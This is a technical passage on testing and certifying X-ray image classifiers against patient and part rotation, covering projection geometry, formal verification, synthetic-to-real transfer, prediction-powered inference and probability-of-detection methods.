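A patient who leans sideways changes the image in almost the same way as rotating the picture. The match is exact only if the axis of the lean passes through the X-ray source at right angles to the detector. Suppose the detector is 1.8 m from the source and the patient leans by 5° about a parallel axis 200 mm lower. This is the same as a 5° turn about the axis through the source plus a shift of 17.4 mm. On the detector, the shift moves a structure 1.5 m from the source by 20.9 mm and one 1.6 m from the source by 19.6 mm. Their relative position changes by 1.3 mm, and a proof about in-plane rotation does not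 cover this change.

Tilting the detector while the source and object stay still stretches one side of the picture and compresses the other. The tilt changes only where the rays meet the detector, so the tilted and untilted pictures are related by a homography, a mapping from one plane to another that keeps straight lines straight. This holds even for a thick object, because the total attenuation along each ray stays the same. With a detector 350 mm wide at 1.8 m from the source, a 5° tilt moves the content at the edges by at most about 2 mm.

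Turning the object, or moving the source around it, sends the rays along new paths through the material. Every pixel then holds a new sum along its ray, which cannot be computed from the old picture alone.

A CT scan, by contrast, stores the object in three dimensions as a grid of small blocks called voxels, so software can turn it in any direction and interpolate between voxels. Testing a classifier that reads single slices still requires the whole volume, because a 5° tilt moves a point 150 mm from the axis by 13 mm, across about 19 slices if they are 0.7 mm apart. Rescanning the turned object can still give a different result from rotating the volume in software, because streaks from metal depend on how the object lies in the scanner and a patient's organs settle differently when the body rolls.

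Geometry also leaves out several effects on brightness. In the detector example, one edge moves closer to the source and receives about 1.7% more radiation, while the other receives about 1.7% less. Turning a flat plate by 20° makes each ray cross 6.4% more metal. Metal absorbs low-energy rays first, so doubling the thickness does not double the attenuation. Scattered rays add a haze that depends on the object's shape and position. *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (2023) examines how this haze affects neural networks that detect defects, including in iron parts.

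### Proofs for a turning camera

Durand and colleagues extended formal verification from flat rotations to movements of a camera. They assume a pinhole camera, in which all light passes through one point, and a flat scene with nothing blocking the view. Each camera movement then corresponds to a homography, for which they derive an exact formula. For a sideways turn (yaw) of angle $\psi$, the pixel in column $u$ takes its value from column

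$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi},$$

where $x_c$ is the centre column and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A similar formula gives the row. Their software bounds each pixel's value over the whole range of angles with the lines of the PWL method, and a solver checks the network against those bounds. The formula breaks down where the denominator is zero, but in their tests this happened only at 72° or more, far outside the ranges they verified.

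The certified fraction for handwritten digits fell quickly as the range widened.

| Yaw range | Certified (MNIST) |
|---|---|
| 0° to 1° | 76% |
| 0° to 2° | 68% |
| 0° to 3° | 57% |
| 0° to 4° | 41% |
| 0° to 5° | 25% |
| 0° to 10° | 0% |

Part of the fall comes from looser bounds, and Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range. The digits also move a long way across the picture. After a yaw of $\psi$, the centre pixel takes its value from a point $f\tan\psi$ away. If the 72° limit applies to the digits' outermost columns, $f$ is about 43 pixels, and a 10° yaw moves the digit by 7.6 pixels in a 28-pixel-wide picture. These images come with no camera position, so Durand and colleagues had to choose the focal length, and a different choice would give different percentages for the same angles.

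Rolling the camera about its viewing direction is exactly an in-plane rotation. For rolls of 0° to 5°, the verifier certified 61% of digits and 69% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 25% and 7% for yaw, a sideways turn. A developer who knows only the in-plane result would overestimate how well these networks handle yaw.

Padding mattered less as the yaw range grew. On CIFAR-10, mirrored borders raised the certified fraction by eight percentage points for turns of 0° to 2.5°, as mentioned earlier, but only from 7% to 9% for turns of 0° to 5°. They made no difference on road signs. Mirrored borders look more natural than black ones, but they still add content that a camera turned sideways would not see.

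The most realistic test used a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible. The verifier certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for camera turns of 1°. The developers had not trained this network specifically for robustness, so such training could improve the result.

These results apply to cameras that record visible light, where each pixel usually shows one point on the nearest opaque surface. Turning the camera about its own centre moves those points across the picture without changing what hides what, so the yaw formula holds for scenes of any depth. In radiography, tilting the detector is equivalent, with the source in place of the camera's centre, but turning the patient is not. To certify robustness to detector tilt, a verifier would need the homography between the two detector positions and bounds on the changes in brightness.

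### Guarantees that use a three-dimensional model

Scenes with depth need a model of what lies behind and beside each visible point. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, used a dense point cloud, a list of coloured points covering every surface in a simulated room. For each test image, software draws 1,000 random camera positions, projects the point cloud for each one, and averages the class probabilities that the network gives the resulting pictures. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the average for the winning class and $p_B$ an upper bound for any other class, the output stays the same for every turn about one axis smaller than

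$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

This is the two-sided version of the earlier smoothing formula. Rotating a digital picture twice doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. The point cloud avoids this problem because software projects each view directly from the three-dimensional points and never rotates an already rotated picture. Two turns of the camera about the same axis therefore equal one turn by the sum of their angles.

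The test set had 120 views of 20 household objects. The table gives results for a 50-layer network trained on moved views, with each certificate at 99% confidence.

| Turn | Range | Correct before the turn | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (in-plane) | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Pitch (up and down) | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Yaw (sideways) | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

Without moved views in training, the certified fractions were 63.3%, 56.7% and 71.7%. Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing on a real robot arm, using ten votes per image and computing no certificates. On 114 test poses with turns of up to 2.5°, smoothing raised worst-case accuracy by one pose for yaw and roll and made no real difference for pitch.

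Some proofs hold without a confidence level, but they cover only very small movements. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* introduced a method based on the same kind of point cloud. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives a turn of 0.00025° as an example for the resulting benchmark. If each proof covers that much in either direction, covering ±5° would take 20,000 proofs.

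For radiographs, a CT volume could take the place of the point cloud. Software can compute a radiograph from the volume as seen from any direction, which medical physicists call a digitally reconstructed radiograph. *Deep Morphing* (2018), on finding bones in X-ray images, describes the steps. The software first converts each voxel's CT number $N$ into an attenuation coefficient. On the standard scale, air is −1,000 and water is 0, so

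$$\mu = \mu_{\text{water}}\left(1 + \frac{N}{1000}\right).$$

It then draws a line from the source to each detector pixel, multiplies each coefficient along the line by the length of the step, adds up the products, and converts the sum into brightness. If water has a coefficient of 0.02 per millimetre, a ray through 100 mm of watery tissue and 10 mm of bone with a CT number of 1,000 has a sum of 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, and $e^{-2.4}$, or 9.1%, of the beam gets through. To turn the patient, the software moves the source and detector around the volume and repeats the sums, so overlapping structures separate by the right amount.

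This simple version ignores scatter and reflection, and *Fast Auto-Differentiable Digitally Reconstructed Radiographs for Solving Inverse Problems in Intraoperative Imaging* (2022) acknowledges that its simulated X-rays are therefore not realistic. Monte Carlo simulation, which follows individual photons, can include scatter, but *DDGS-CT* (2024) points out that someone first has to assign a material and its physical properties to each voxel. Fine defects are also hard to simulate. A crack 0.05 mm wide fills only a tenth of the width of a 0.5 mm voxel, so a factory would need a much finer CT scan or a design model with cracks added by software.

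Smoothing over patient turns would be hard to use in a hospital, because the guarantee applies to a vote over many turned views of each new patient. A hospital can't compute those views from a single radiograph, and taking more exposures would add radiation. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) offers a better starting point. Its method votes over copies of one picture with random pixel noise added, as in *TSS*, and uses the three-dimensional model only to bound how much the picture can change within each small part of the range of movement. The method certified about 80% of images using 30% of the projected views, and an extended version needs only a point cloud from a single frame.

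A developer could adapt the idea by certifying the classifier on archived patients who have CT volumes, then deploying it on patients who have only a radiograph. The published work on camera movement concerns ordinary cameras, and *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends it to robot actions. Any flaw in the computed radiographs would also affect the certificates.

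### Measured effects of turning the patient

X-raying real patients at a series of rotations for a test would expose them to extra radiation for no medical benefit. *Effects of axial malrotation on posterior tibial slope measurement*, a study of knees, calls this ethically and logistically infeasible, so most of the evidence comes from computer-generated radiographs.

Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data*, computed chest radiographs from the CT volumes of 116 patients, with the patient turned from −20° to +20° in steps of 2°. They placed the source 150 cm from the patient and the detector 30 cm behind. Their networks outlined the collarbones for positioning checks. The table gives Dice scores for 20 test patients. A Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by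 the sum of their areas, so 100% is a perfect match.

| Patient's turn | Trained on real X-rays | Plus computed, nearly straight | Plus computed, all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20° to −12° | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| −10° to −4° | 82.9% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| −2° to +2° | 83.8% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| +4° to +10° | 86.4% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| +12° to +20° | 76.7% | 86.0% | 89.0% |

The network trained on real X-rays did worst on the most turned patients, who are the most important for a positioning check to catch. A publicly available network's score fell further, from 62.3% on nearly straight patients to 48.7% and 53.3% on those turned furthest in each direction. Below 12° the pattern is less clear, because the first network scored higher at +4° to +10° than on straight patients.

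Training on computed radiographs from all angles almost removed the effect of the turn. However, most of the gain at the extremes came from adding nearly straight views, which accounted for 9.3 of the 12.2 points gained at +12° to +20°. The test images were computed in the same way, so much of the improvement probably came from learning how computed radiographs look.

In the knee study, software measured how far the top of the shinbone slopes backwards. The measured slope tended to increase roughly linearly as the leg turned inwards, although the bone had not changed. *3D reconstruction of proximal femoral fracture from biplanar radiographs* tests a network that rebuilds a broken thigh bone from two radiographs taken at right angles. When the angle between the two views was off by 5°, the average distance between the rebuilt and true surfaces increased by 15.85%, and at 10° it increased by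 50.96%.

These networks draw outlines, measure slopes or rebuild shapes, so the results don't show how often a diagnosis would change. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* tested classifiers for seven findings on chest X-rays. Simulating a 50% or 75% cut in radiation dose changed AUROC by less than 0.005 on average, and patient positioning had a larger effect. But the positioning comparison splits the images into groups instead of turning the same patient by a known angle, and the groups can differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients are.

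A hospital could use its own archive to estimate how often a patient's turn changes the classifier's label. When a radiographer rejects a chest X-ray because the patient had turned and repeats it straight away, the two images show the same patient with the same disease at two angles. The developer can measure both angles from the collarbones and count how often the labels differ. The hospital could also keep turned images away from the classifier. In *Learning Patient Rotation Using Synthetic X-ray Images from 3D CT Volumes*, Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate the patient's turn from one radiograph, so that a technician knows whether to repeat the exposure.

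### Measured effects of tilting the part

Measurements of how tilt affects the detection of cracks in metal are older and come from people reading film. A US military inspection manual, *T.O. 33B-1-1*, lists the probability of finding a crack at different angles to the beam. The middle column below gives the beam's longest path through the 0.05 mm crack described earlier.

| Angle between beam and crack | Calculated gap | Probability of detection (manual) |
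|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 mm | 96% |
| 3° | 0.96 mm | 89% |
| 6° | 0.48 mm | 82% |
| 9° | 0.32 mm | 75% |
| 15° | 0.19 mm | 48% |
| 21° | 0.14 mm | 30% |
| 27° | 0.11 mm | 23% |
| 45° | 0.07 mm | 4% |

The calculated gap shrinks faster than the probability of detection. The manual's figures don't describe this crack, and wider cracks or blurrier images would make the decline more gradual. The Army's edition gives the same explanation as the calculation. In *TM 1 1500 335 23 566*, the crack's image loses contrast and broadens as the angle grows, until it blends into the background. *TM 1 1500 335 23 616* advises relying on radiography only for cracks within about 7° of the beam.

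Very tight cracks can disappear at smaller angles. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), which simulates weld radiographs, states that a change of a few degrees can turn an easily detected crack into one with no contrast. In *Radiography of Thin Section Welds, Part 1*, inspectors cut open welds to confirm 13 real flat defects and compared 284 combinations of defect and radiograph. Detection became harder with thicker metal, narrower gaps and larger angles.

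Beam spread uses up some of the tolerance even before the part moves. If a plate 12 inches long lies 72 inches from the source, rays reach its ends at 4.8° from the perpendicular, so a crack that runs straight down into the plate at either end is already 4.8° out of line with the rays. If the plate tilts by 5°, the angle becomes 9.8° at one end and 0.2° at the other. By the manual's figures, the chance of finding the crack would be just under 75% at the first end and about 96% at the second.

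The film figures may not carry over to digital detectors. *Issues with Qualification of Radiographic NDE Techniques*, a NASA assessment of how well radiography finds fatigue cracks, used tests and simulations at various beam angles to compare digital detectors with computed radiography, which records the image on a reusable plate. Crack length alone is also a poor measure of what a system can detect. Koshti (2013), in *Modeling the X-Ray Process, and X-ray Flaw Size Parameter for POD Studies*, proposes a flaw size measure that accounts for the set-up and geometry and tracks image contrast.

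A neural network might find fainter cracks than a person can, or miss ones that a person would see, so the developer has to measure the network's own curve. This is easier with parts than with patients, because radiation dose isn't a concern. The developer can take castings with known cracks in several directions, mount them on a turntable and scan them at every degree. A score that falls steadily towards the threshold as the crack loses contrast suggests that the physics of imaging is the cause, but if the label changes while the crack is still clearly visible, the classifier is at fault.

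When the contrast is gone, retraining the classifier won't help, and the factory needs either a tighter fixture or more exposures. *Determining a number of x-ray shots for inspection of welds* (2024) notes that in crack inspection the beam must be within a small angle of the expected crack plane, for example ±5°, and that industry applies this rule inconsistently for lack of precise guidelines. Suppose cracks could run outwards from the centre of a pipe in any direction, and parallel rays pass through both walls. Each exposure then covers a 10° range of crack directions on each side of the pipe, so a full inspection takes at least 18 exposures.

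## Carrying results from synthetic scans to real ones

Scanning real castings at every degree takes time, and scanning patients at several angles exposes them to extra radiation. With simulated scans, a developer can run the same tests on thousands of objects overnight. These scans come either from a model of the object and the imaging physics or from a generative model trained on real scans. Before relying on them, the developer has to decide which result must also hold for real scans: the classifier's accuracy, its label change rate, or the ranking of several candidate classifiers.

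Synthetic scans can rank classifiers correctly but still underestimate how often rotation changes their labels. Suppose rotating simulated castings changes 2% of classifier A's labels and 3% of classifier B's, while rotating real castings changes 5% and 8%. A is better in both cases, but a developer with a limit of 4% would approve both classifiers based on the simulation, even though both exceed the limit on real castings.

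The label change rate can also mislead when accuracy falls sharply on real scans. If a classifier finds only 11% of the cracks in upright real castings, turning the castings can make it lose at most those 11%. Its label change rate may then be lower on real scans than on simulated ones. The developer should therefore also report the share of correctly classified scans that the classifier gets wrong when the object turns.

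Even a constant difference between synthetic and real scores can make the label change rate measured on synthetic scans wrong for real ones. Suppose a 5° turn lowers a simulated crack's score from 0.80 to 0.65 and the real crack's score from 0.60 to 0.45. The simulation reproduces the effect of the turn exactly, but with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses only the real crack after the turn.

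### What each kind of test leaves out

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated objects, turned in the simulation | Known angles, changed projections, any number of cases | Real noise, scatter, texture, defect shapes and positioning, except as far as the simulation models them |
| Real scans, rotated by software | Real texture, anatomy and defects | Changed projections, and fresh noise at the new angle |
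| Phantoms or test parts, physically turned | Real detector, noise and scatter at each angle | Natural variety of bodies and defects |
| Production parts or patients, physically turned | Everything, at the recorded angles | Rare angles, rare defects and other sites |

The table starts with the evidence that is easiest to obtain and ends with the most realistic, but a lower row does not always make the ones above it unnecessary. For example, a simulation can show what happens when a patient turns one shoulder towards the detector, but rotating a real scan in software can't.

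Software rotation also weakens noise, because it averages neighbouring pixels. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, bilinear interpolation leaves about two thirds of its strength on average. A scan of a physically rotated object has full-strength noise, so a classifier that mistakes noise for fine cracks may pass the digital test and fail the physical one. A weak row of detector pixels stays horizontal in the image when the patient turns, but tilts when software rotates the image.

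A phantom is an artificial body that absorbs X-rays much as tissue does. A hospital can scan it at any number of angles, but the scans still show only one body. Test parts with machined notches are similarly limited, because a notch has straight sides while a real crack winds and may close up in places. The notch and the crack can therefore become hard to see at different scan angles.

Scans from generative models are harder to use for rotation tests because they have no underlying object to turn. In *SYNOSIS* (2024), Fulir, Jeziorski and colleagues instead used computer graphics to simulate images of metal surfaces. They argue that generated images can look realistic and still contain errors, and that developers have little control over what appears in them.

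### How much performance survives on real scans

The largest drop in recall comes from X-ray images of aluminium car wheels. *Towards Reducing Data Acquisition and Labeling for Defect Detection using Simulated Data* (Kemeter, Hvingelby et al., 2024) reports on 8,500 simulated images with over 35,000 defects and 2,386 real images with over 12,000. A network trained only on simulated images had an average recall above 90% on other simulated images and at most 11% on real ones. Recall is the share of defects the network finds, here averaged over four rules for how closely its box must match the defect. Every image contained a defect, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms on good wheels.

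Part of the difference was visible in the images, where brightness varied more smoothly across the simulated wheels than across the real ones. In earlier work, adding rotations and other variation to the simulated images had narrowed the gap slightly, but neither result shows how often turning a wheel changes the network's output.

Fulir and colleagues matched simulation to reality more closely. They photographed milled and sandblasted aluminium parts, measured the surface texture, and simulated the same parts under the same camera and lights. They trained networks to mark dents and scratches pixel by pixel, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of defect pixels found with the share of marked pixels that are correct. Networks trained on simulated images scored 51.5% on simulated images but 31.6% on real ones. Networks trained on real images scored 52.6% on real images, so the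 drop was not simply due to real images being harder. These scores come from the best of five training runs, and typical runs may differ.

That experiment also suggested that the networks were sensitive to rotation. They missed some diagonal scratches that were about as visible as the ones they found. Their training had included random image rotations of up to 15°. Nobody turned the parts to check whether the networks would then find the missed scratches, so it is unknown how many were missed because of their angle.

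A classifier trained on simulated scans can usually score defects above good surfaces on real scans, yet still raise many false alarms at a threshold set on the simulated ones. In *Subspace Representations for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in 3-D Surface Inspection*, Chowdhury, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulated dents and tested them on 1,197 real 3D scans of ten kinds of object. They divided each scan into small windows and measured how often a window with a defect scored higher than a good one. For one combination of network and decision rule, this rate fell from 98.6% on simulated scans to 83.7% on real ones. At the threshold set on simulated scans, the same combination flagged 72% of the good windows in real scans. Most other combinations flagged between 40% and 100%, and the original dent detector flagged 24%.

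For a rotation test, this means resetting the threshold on real scans before counting label changes. Scans near the threshold are the most likely to change label, and a threshold set on simulated data puts the wrong scans near it. A model that ranks windows usefully may still not rank whole objects usefully. In the same experiment, detection of defective objects stayed at about chance because threads, rims and edges could score higher than the defects.

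In a second test, Chowdhury and colleagues compared each of 597 scans of other objects with scans of good parts aligned to it. Misaligning five of the twelve kinds of object by 2° lowered the object-level AUROC from 0.80 to 0.68. This shows how much the comparison depends on alignment, but the researchers changed the angle in software, without rescanning the objects.

Fok and colleagues' collarbone experiment measured the effect of turning the patient, but the test radiographs of turned patients were synthetic. The results therefore don't show whether training on synthetic radiographs also helps with real radiographs of turned patients.

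| Experiment | Measure | On synthetic scans | On real scans | Role of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeter and colleagues | Average recall | Over 90% | At most 11% | Variation in simulated images |
| Fulir and colleagues | F1 score | 51.5% | 31.6% | Random turns in training |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Window AUC | 0.986 | 0.837 | Separate alignment test |

The first two rows measure accuracy and the third measures ranking. None gives a label change rate for physically turned objects.

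### Comparing features instead of failures

An easier check compares the features that the classifier computes for simulated and real scans. It needs no labels, so a factory can run it on good parts before it has any scans of real defects.

Chowdhury and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for a classifier that describes each class by an average feature list and the directions in which that class varies most. The classifier measures how much of a new window's features each description leaves unexplained, and chooses the class with the smaller remainder. If real scans shift all features by $\delta$, the difference between the two remainders changes by at most

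$$\lVert (I-P_n)\,\delta\rVert + \lVert (I-P_d)\,\delta\rVert,$$

where $P_n$ and $P_d$ keep only the part of $\delta$ that lies along the directions of the normal and dent classes. A shift along directions that both classes share changes nothing. Only the part outside can move the decision.

$\delta$ was estimated from ten good scans of each kind of object. For one network, the bound allowed the average margin to move by up to 10.2 times its normal spread on simulated scans, and it moved by 4.8 times that spread. On good scans not used for the estimate, the average movement stayed within the bound in all 100 combinations of network, object and scale.

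However, the bound covers only the average shift. If half the real scans shift one way and half the other, their average features can still match those of the simulated scans. Individual good windows varied much more on real scans than on simulated ones, and the researchers did not measure how the features of real defects shift.

The inequality also holds when $\delta$ is the change in one scan's features as the object rotates. A developer could use it for a classifier of this type at each measured angle, but not at the angles in between.

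Fulir and colleagues compared simulated and real images of three surface textures using a structural similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Sandblasted surfaces scored 0.90, and two milled textures scored 0.56 and 0.59. Comparing overall brightness gave similarities of 0.93 to 0.98 for all three, which would have hidden most of the difference. The network trained on simulated images also did best on real sandblasted surfaces, with an F1 score of 41.7%, compared with 23.5% and 26.4% on the milled ones. With only three textures, this pattern is just a reason to investigate further.

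Similar features in synthetic and real scans do not prove that a classifier is equally robust on both, because the features are usually compared on upright scans. A simulated crack and a real one can look alike at 0° but fade at different rates as the part turns. Even at the same angle, a small difference in features can change the label when the classifier's margin is narrow.

The choice of network also matters. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of pre-training a network on photographs. The newer one, DINOv3, gave better results on colour images after further training, but the older ImageNet pre-training worked better on X-ray images of castings. A distance computed with a general-purpose network may therefore miss differences that affect the deployed classifier, so the developer should use the classifier's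 own features.

### Scanning and simulating the same objects

A more direct check is to scan real objects at several angles, simulate the same objects at the same angles, and compare the classifier's outputs pair by pair. In a factory, the developer would pick castings at random from several moulds and shifts, make a high-resolution CT scan of each to use as the simulation model, and then rotate each casting on a turntable for the real scans. The simulation has to use the same source position, exposure and detector settings as the real scans.

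Each casting should also be scanned upright twice without being moved. If the classifier labels the two scans differently, noise alone can change the label, and even an otherwise perfect simulation can't predict every change. Averaging the results of several simulations with different noise and slightly different angles then gives a better prediction than a single run. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did something similar for a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. For each real starting position, they averaged the results from 20 simulated positions in a 2 cm square around it.

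Hospitals can use the rejected and repeated chest X-rays mentioned earlier if the patient also has a recent CT scan. The developer can compute radiographs from the CT volume at both angles and check whether the classifier's label changes between them when it changes between the real X-rays. The match will be imperfect because patients usually lie down with their arms raised for a CT scan and often stand for a chest X-ray.

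The developer must compare simulated and real scans at the same angles. If the simulation covers 41 angles but the turntable stopped at only five, only those five belong in the comparison. The developer must also keep the objects used to adjust the simulation separate from those used to validate it. Otherwise the simulation may match the validation castings well but fail to match the next batch.

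Comparing only the total number of label changes in real and simulated scans is not enough. If 9 of 200 real castings and 9 of their 200 simulated counterparts change label, the rates are equal, but the two sets of nine may have no casting in common. The simulation would then be no help in finding the real castings whose labels change.

### Correcting the simulated rate

Suppose a developer simulates scans of 5,000 castings and finds that the classifier's label changes under rotation for 2.0% of them. The developer then both scans and simulates another 200 castings, and the label changes for 9 of the real scans and 4 of the simulated ones. The real rate is higher by 5 in 200, or 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.0% + 2.5% = 4.5%.

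This is an example of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Let $y_i$ be 1 if real casting $i$ changes label and 0 if not, and let $f_i$ be the same for its simulation. With $n$ pairs and $N$ extra simulations $\tilde f_j$, the estimate is

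$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated rate and the second corrects its average error. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{s^2_f}{N}},$$

where $s^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the differences within pairs and $s^2_f$ the variance of the simulated results. It depends on how many changes coincide.

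| | 2 changes coincide | All 4 coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Real and simulated labels both change | 2 | 4 |
| Only the real label changes | 7 | 5 |
| Only the simulated label changes | 2 | 0 |
| Neither changes | 189 | 191 |
| Corrected estimate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Standard error | 1.50 points | 1.12 points |

The 200 real scans alone also give 4.5%, with a standard error of 1.47 points. If only two changes coincide, the 5,000 simulations therefore do not improve the estimate. If all four coincide, the result is as precise as about 340 real scans would give. Running more simulations would hardly help, because the 200 pairs limit the precision. Even an unlimited number of simulations would reduce the standard error only from 1.12 to 1.10 points.

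The corrected estimate matches the rate on the real scans here because the simulated rate is 2.0% in both the pairs and the larger set. If 3.0% of the 5,000 simulations had changed label, the estimate would have been 5.5%. The higher simulated rate in the larger set would suggest that the 200 paired castings happened to be easier than average.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions. With a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the real scans, and with a weight of one, it is the formula above. When only two changes coincide, the best weight is about 0.45 and the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. With enough data, a weight chosen to minimize the standard error is essentially never worse than ignoring the simulation.

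How many real trials simulation can save depends on how well simulated and real results agree. Badithela and colleagues paired 60 real trials of a robot picking up objects with simulations of the same trials. Adding hundreds of unpaired simulations cut the number of real trials needed by over 25% at a correlation of 0.72 and over 20% at 0.59, but saved none at about −0.05. A driving experiment in *Sim2Val* (2025) used a related method at a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired scenes were as informative as 807 real ones. That simulator reconstructed each scene from a recorded drive, so it had far more information about each case than a model of a typical casting would. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate robots.

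The method assumes that the paired and unpaired cases come from the same population. If the 200 pairs are ordinary castings and the 5,000 simulations are design models with cracks drawn by software, the correction estimated from the pairs may not apply to the simulations. A hospital that simulates only patients with CT scans has the same problem, because patients who need a CT scan are often sicker than those who have only an X-ray.

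The formula's interval can be too narrow when failures are rare. Suppose none of the 200 pairs changes label in either version, and 5 of the 5,000 simulations do. The formula gives a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.09 points, because every difference within the pairs is zero. But finding no label changes in 200 real scans is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that stay valid for small samples. A developer with a strict limit on missed diseases needs such intervals too, and still needs scans from many real patients even with simulation.

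### Probability of detection

Engineers in non-destructive testing, who look for flaws without damaging the part, have long had too few real defects to test on. They describe an inspection by its probability of detection, $\text{POD}(a)$, the chance that it finds a flaw of size $a$. When each result is simply a hit or a miss, a common choice is to fit the curve

$$\text{POD}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1\ln a)}},$$

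where the data determine $b_0$ and $b_1$. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) sets out a procedure for such data.

Thompson, Brasche and colleagues report in *Recent Advances in Model-Assisted Probability of Detection* that engineers often define the limit of an inspection as the flaw size with a POD of 90% at 95% confidence. NASA uses this 90/95 criterion for parts whose fracture would be critical. Finding 29 out of 29 cracks of one size meets it, since an inspection with a POD of 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. To include rotation, the developer should count a crack as found only if the classifier finds it at every tested angle.

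Separate probability of detection (POD) curves for each angle are weaker evidence, because the classifier may miss different cracks at different angles. If the POD is 90% at both 0° and 5°, up to 20% of the cracks may change label between the two angles.

The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is a widely used, nonbinding handbook on such studies. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, it covers experiment design, specimen making and the trade-off between detection and false alarms. The specimens are the main expense. Thompson and colleagues say a study often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is why engineers add simulation.

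One way to carry results from synthetic scans to real ones is to start from a measured probability of detection (POD) curve and use simulation to predict how it changes in a new situation. Suppose an inspection finds 90% of cracks 1.2 mm long when the part is straight, and simulation predicts that a 5° tilt reduces every crack's signal to 60% of its original strength. If the signal is proportional to crack length and its random variation remains the same fraction of the signal, a crack in the tilted part must be 1.2/0.6 = 2.0 mm long to have the same 90% chance of detection.

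Another approach uses physics to simulate the sources of variation that engineers understand well, such as geometry, and measures the rest, such as differences between operators and machines. An automatic classifier removes the variation added by the person reading the scan, but the scanner and the person loading the part still add some.

Thompson and colleagues stress that simulation alone does not give a POD. More runs can reduce the statistical uncertainty to almost nothing, but they don't correct errors in the physics. In one programme, engineers treated their ultrasonic simulations as accurate to within 3 decibels, or a factor of about 1.4 in signal. With the same error in the tilt example, the required crack length could be from 1.4 to 2.8 mm.

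Engineers can check such predictions against real flaws. *Transfer function model-assisted probability of detection* (2012) reports ultrasonic inspections of aircraft joints using four sets of specimens, one for each combination of two types of structure and two types of defect. The researchers used three sets to predict the probability-of-detection curves for the fourth, which contained real cracks from aircraft in service, and compared these predictions with the observed curves. A developer could do the same with machined and natural cracks in straight and tilted parts, reserving the natural cracks in tilted parts for the check.

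*Combining of different data pools for calculating a reliable POD* addresses the same shortage in radiography by pooling several sets of data. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach for Adaptive Model-Assisted Probability of Detection*, Scheirer, Holland and Meeker compare simulation and experiment across several kinds of specimen and test conditions. Their method estimates two scaling factors for each combination of specimen and condition. If the factors are similar across combinations, simulation greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. If they vary widely, the method does not use the simulation results. Treating each angle as a test condition could show whether a simulation that works at 0° also works at 5°.

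### Certificates for simulated scans

A certificate for a simulated scan of a casting covers only rotated copies of that scan. A real scan of the same casting has different noise, texture and scatter, so the certificate does not cover it, even at the same angle.

It is difficult to account for the differences between synthetic and real scans within the proof. If real noise typically changes each pixel by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel radiograph is an L2 distance of about 10 from its noise-free simulation. A smoothing certificate with a pixel noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 unanimous votes covers a distance of only about 1.6. The proof would need a different description of the noise, or a classifier that removes most of the noise before classifying the scan.

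None of the synthetic-to-real experiments described above shows that a rotation certificate for a synthetic scan predicts how the classifier behaves when the real object turns. Kemeter's, Fulir's and Chowdhury's teams computed no rotation certificates. Hu and colleagues certified computed views but not the images from their real robot arm.

Pairing a simulated scan of each casting with real scans of it could help show whether certificates carry over. Suppose 120 of 200 castings are certified in simulation, and the classifier's label doesn't change for any of those 120 when the real castings are rotated on a turntable. Then, at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of such castings would change label at the tested angles. If 8 of the other 80 do change label, the certificate also helps to separate safe castings from risky ones. The result would be a statistical estimate for that factory's castings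 and scanner, and a new alloy or detector would require new pairs.

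## Combining the evidence into a release decision

A developer's tilt surveys, tests, attempted proofs and scans of real parts may fill several reports covering different images, angles and software versions. An assurance case is a written argument that connects these results to one claim about the product. It lists the assumptions behind each step and the remaining risk. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

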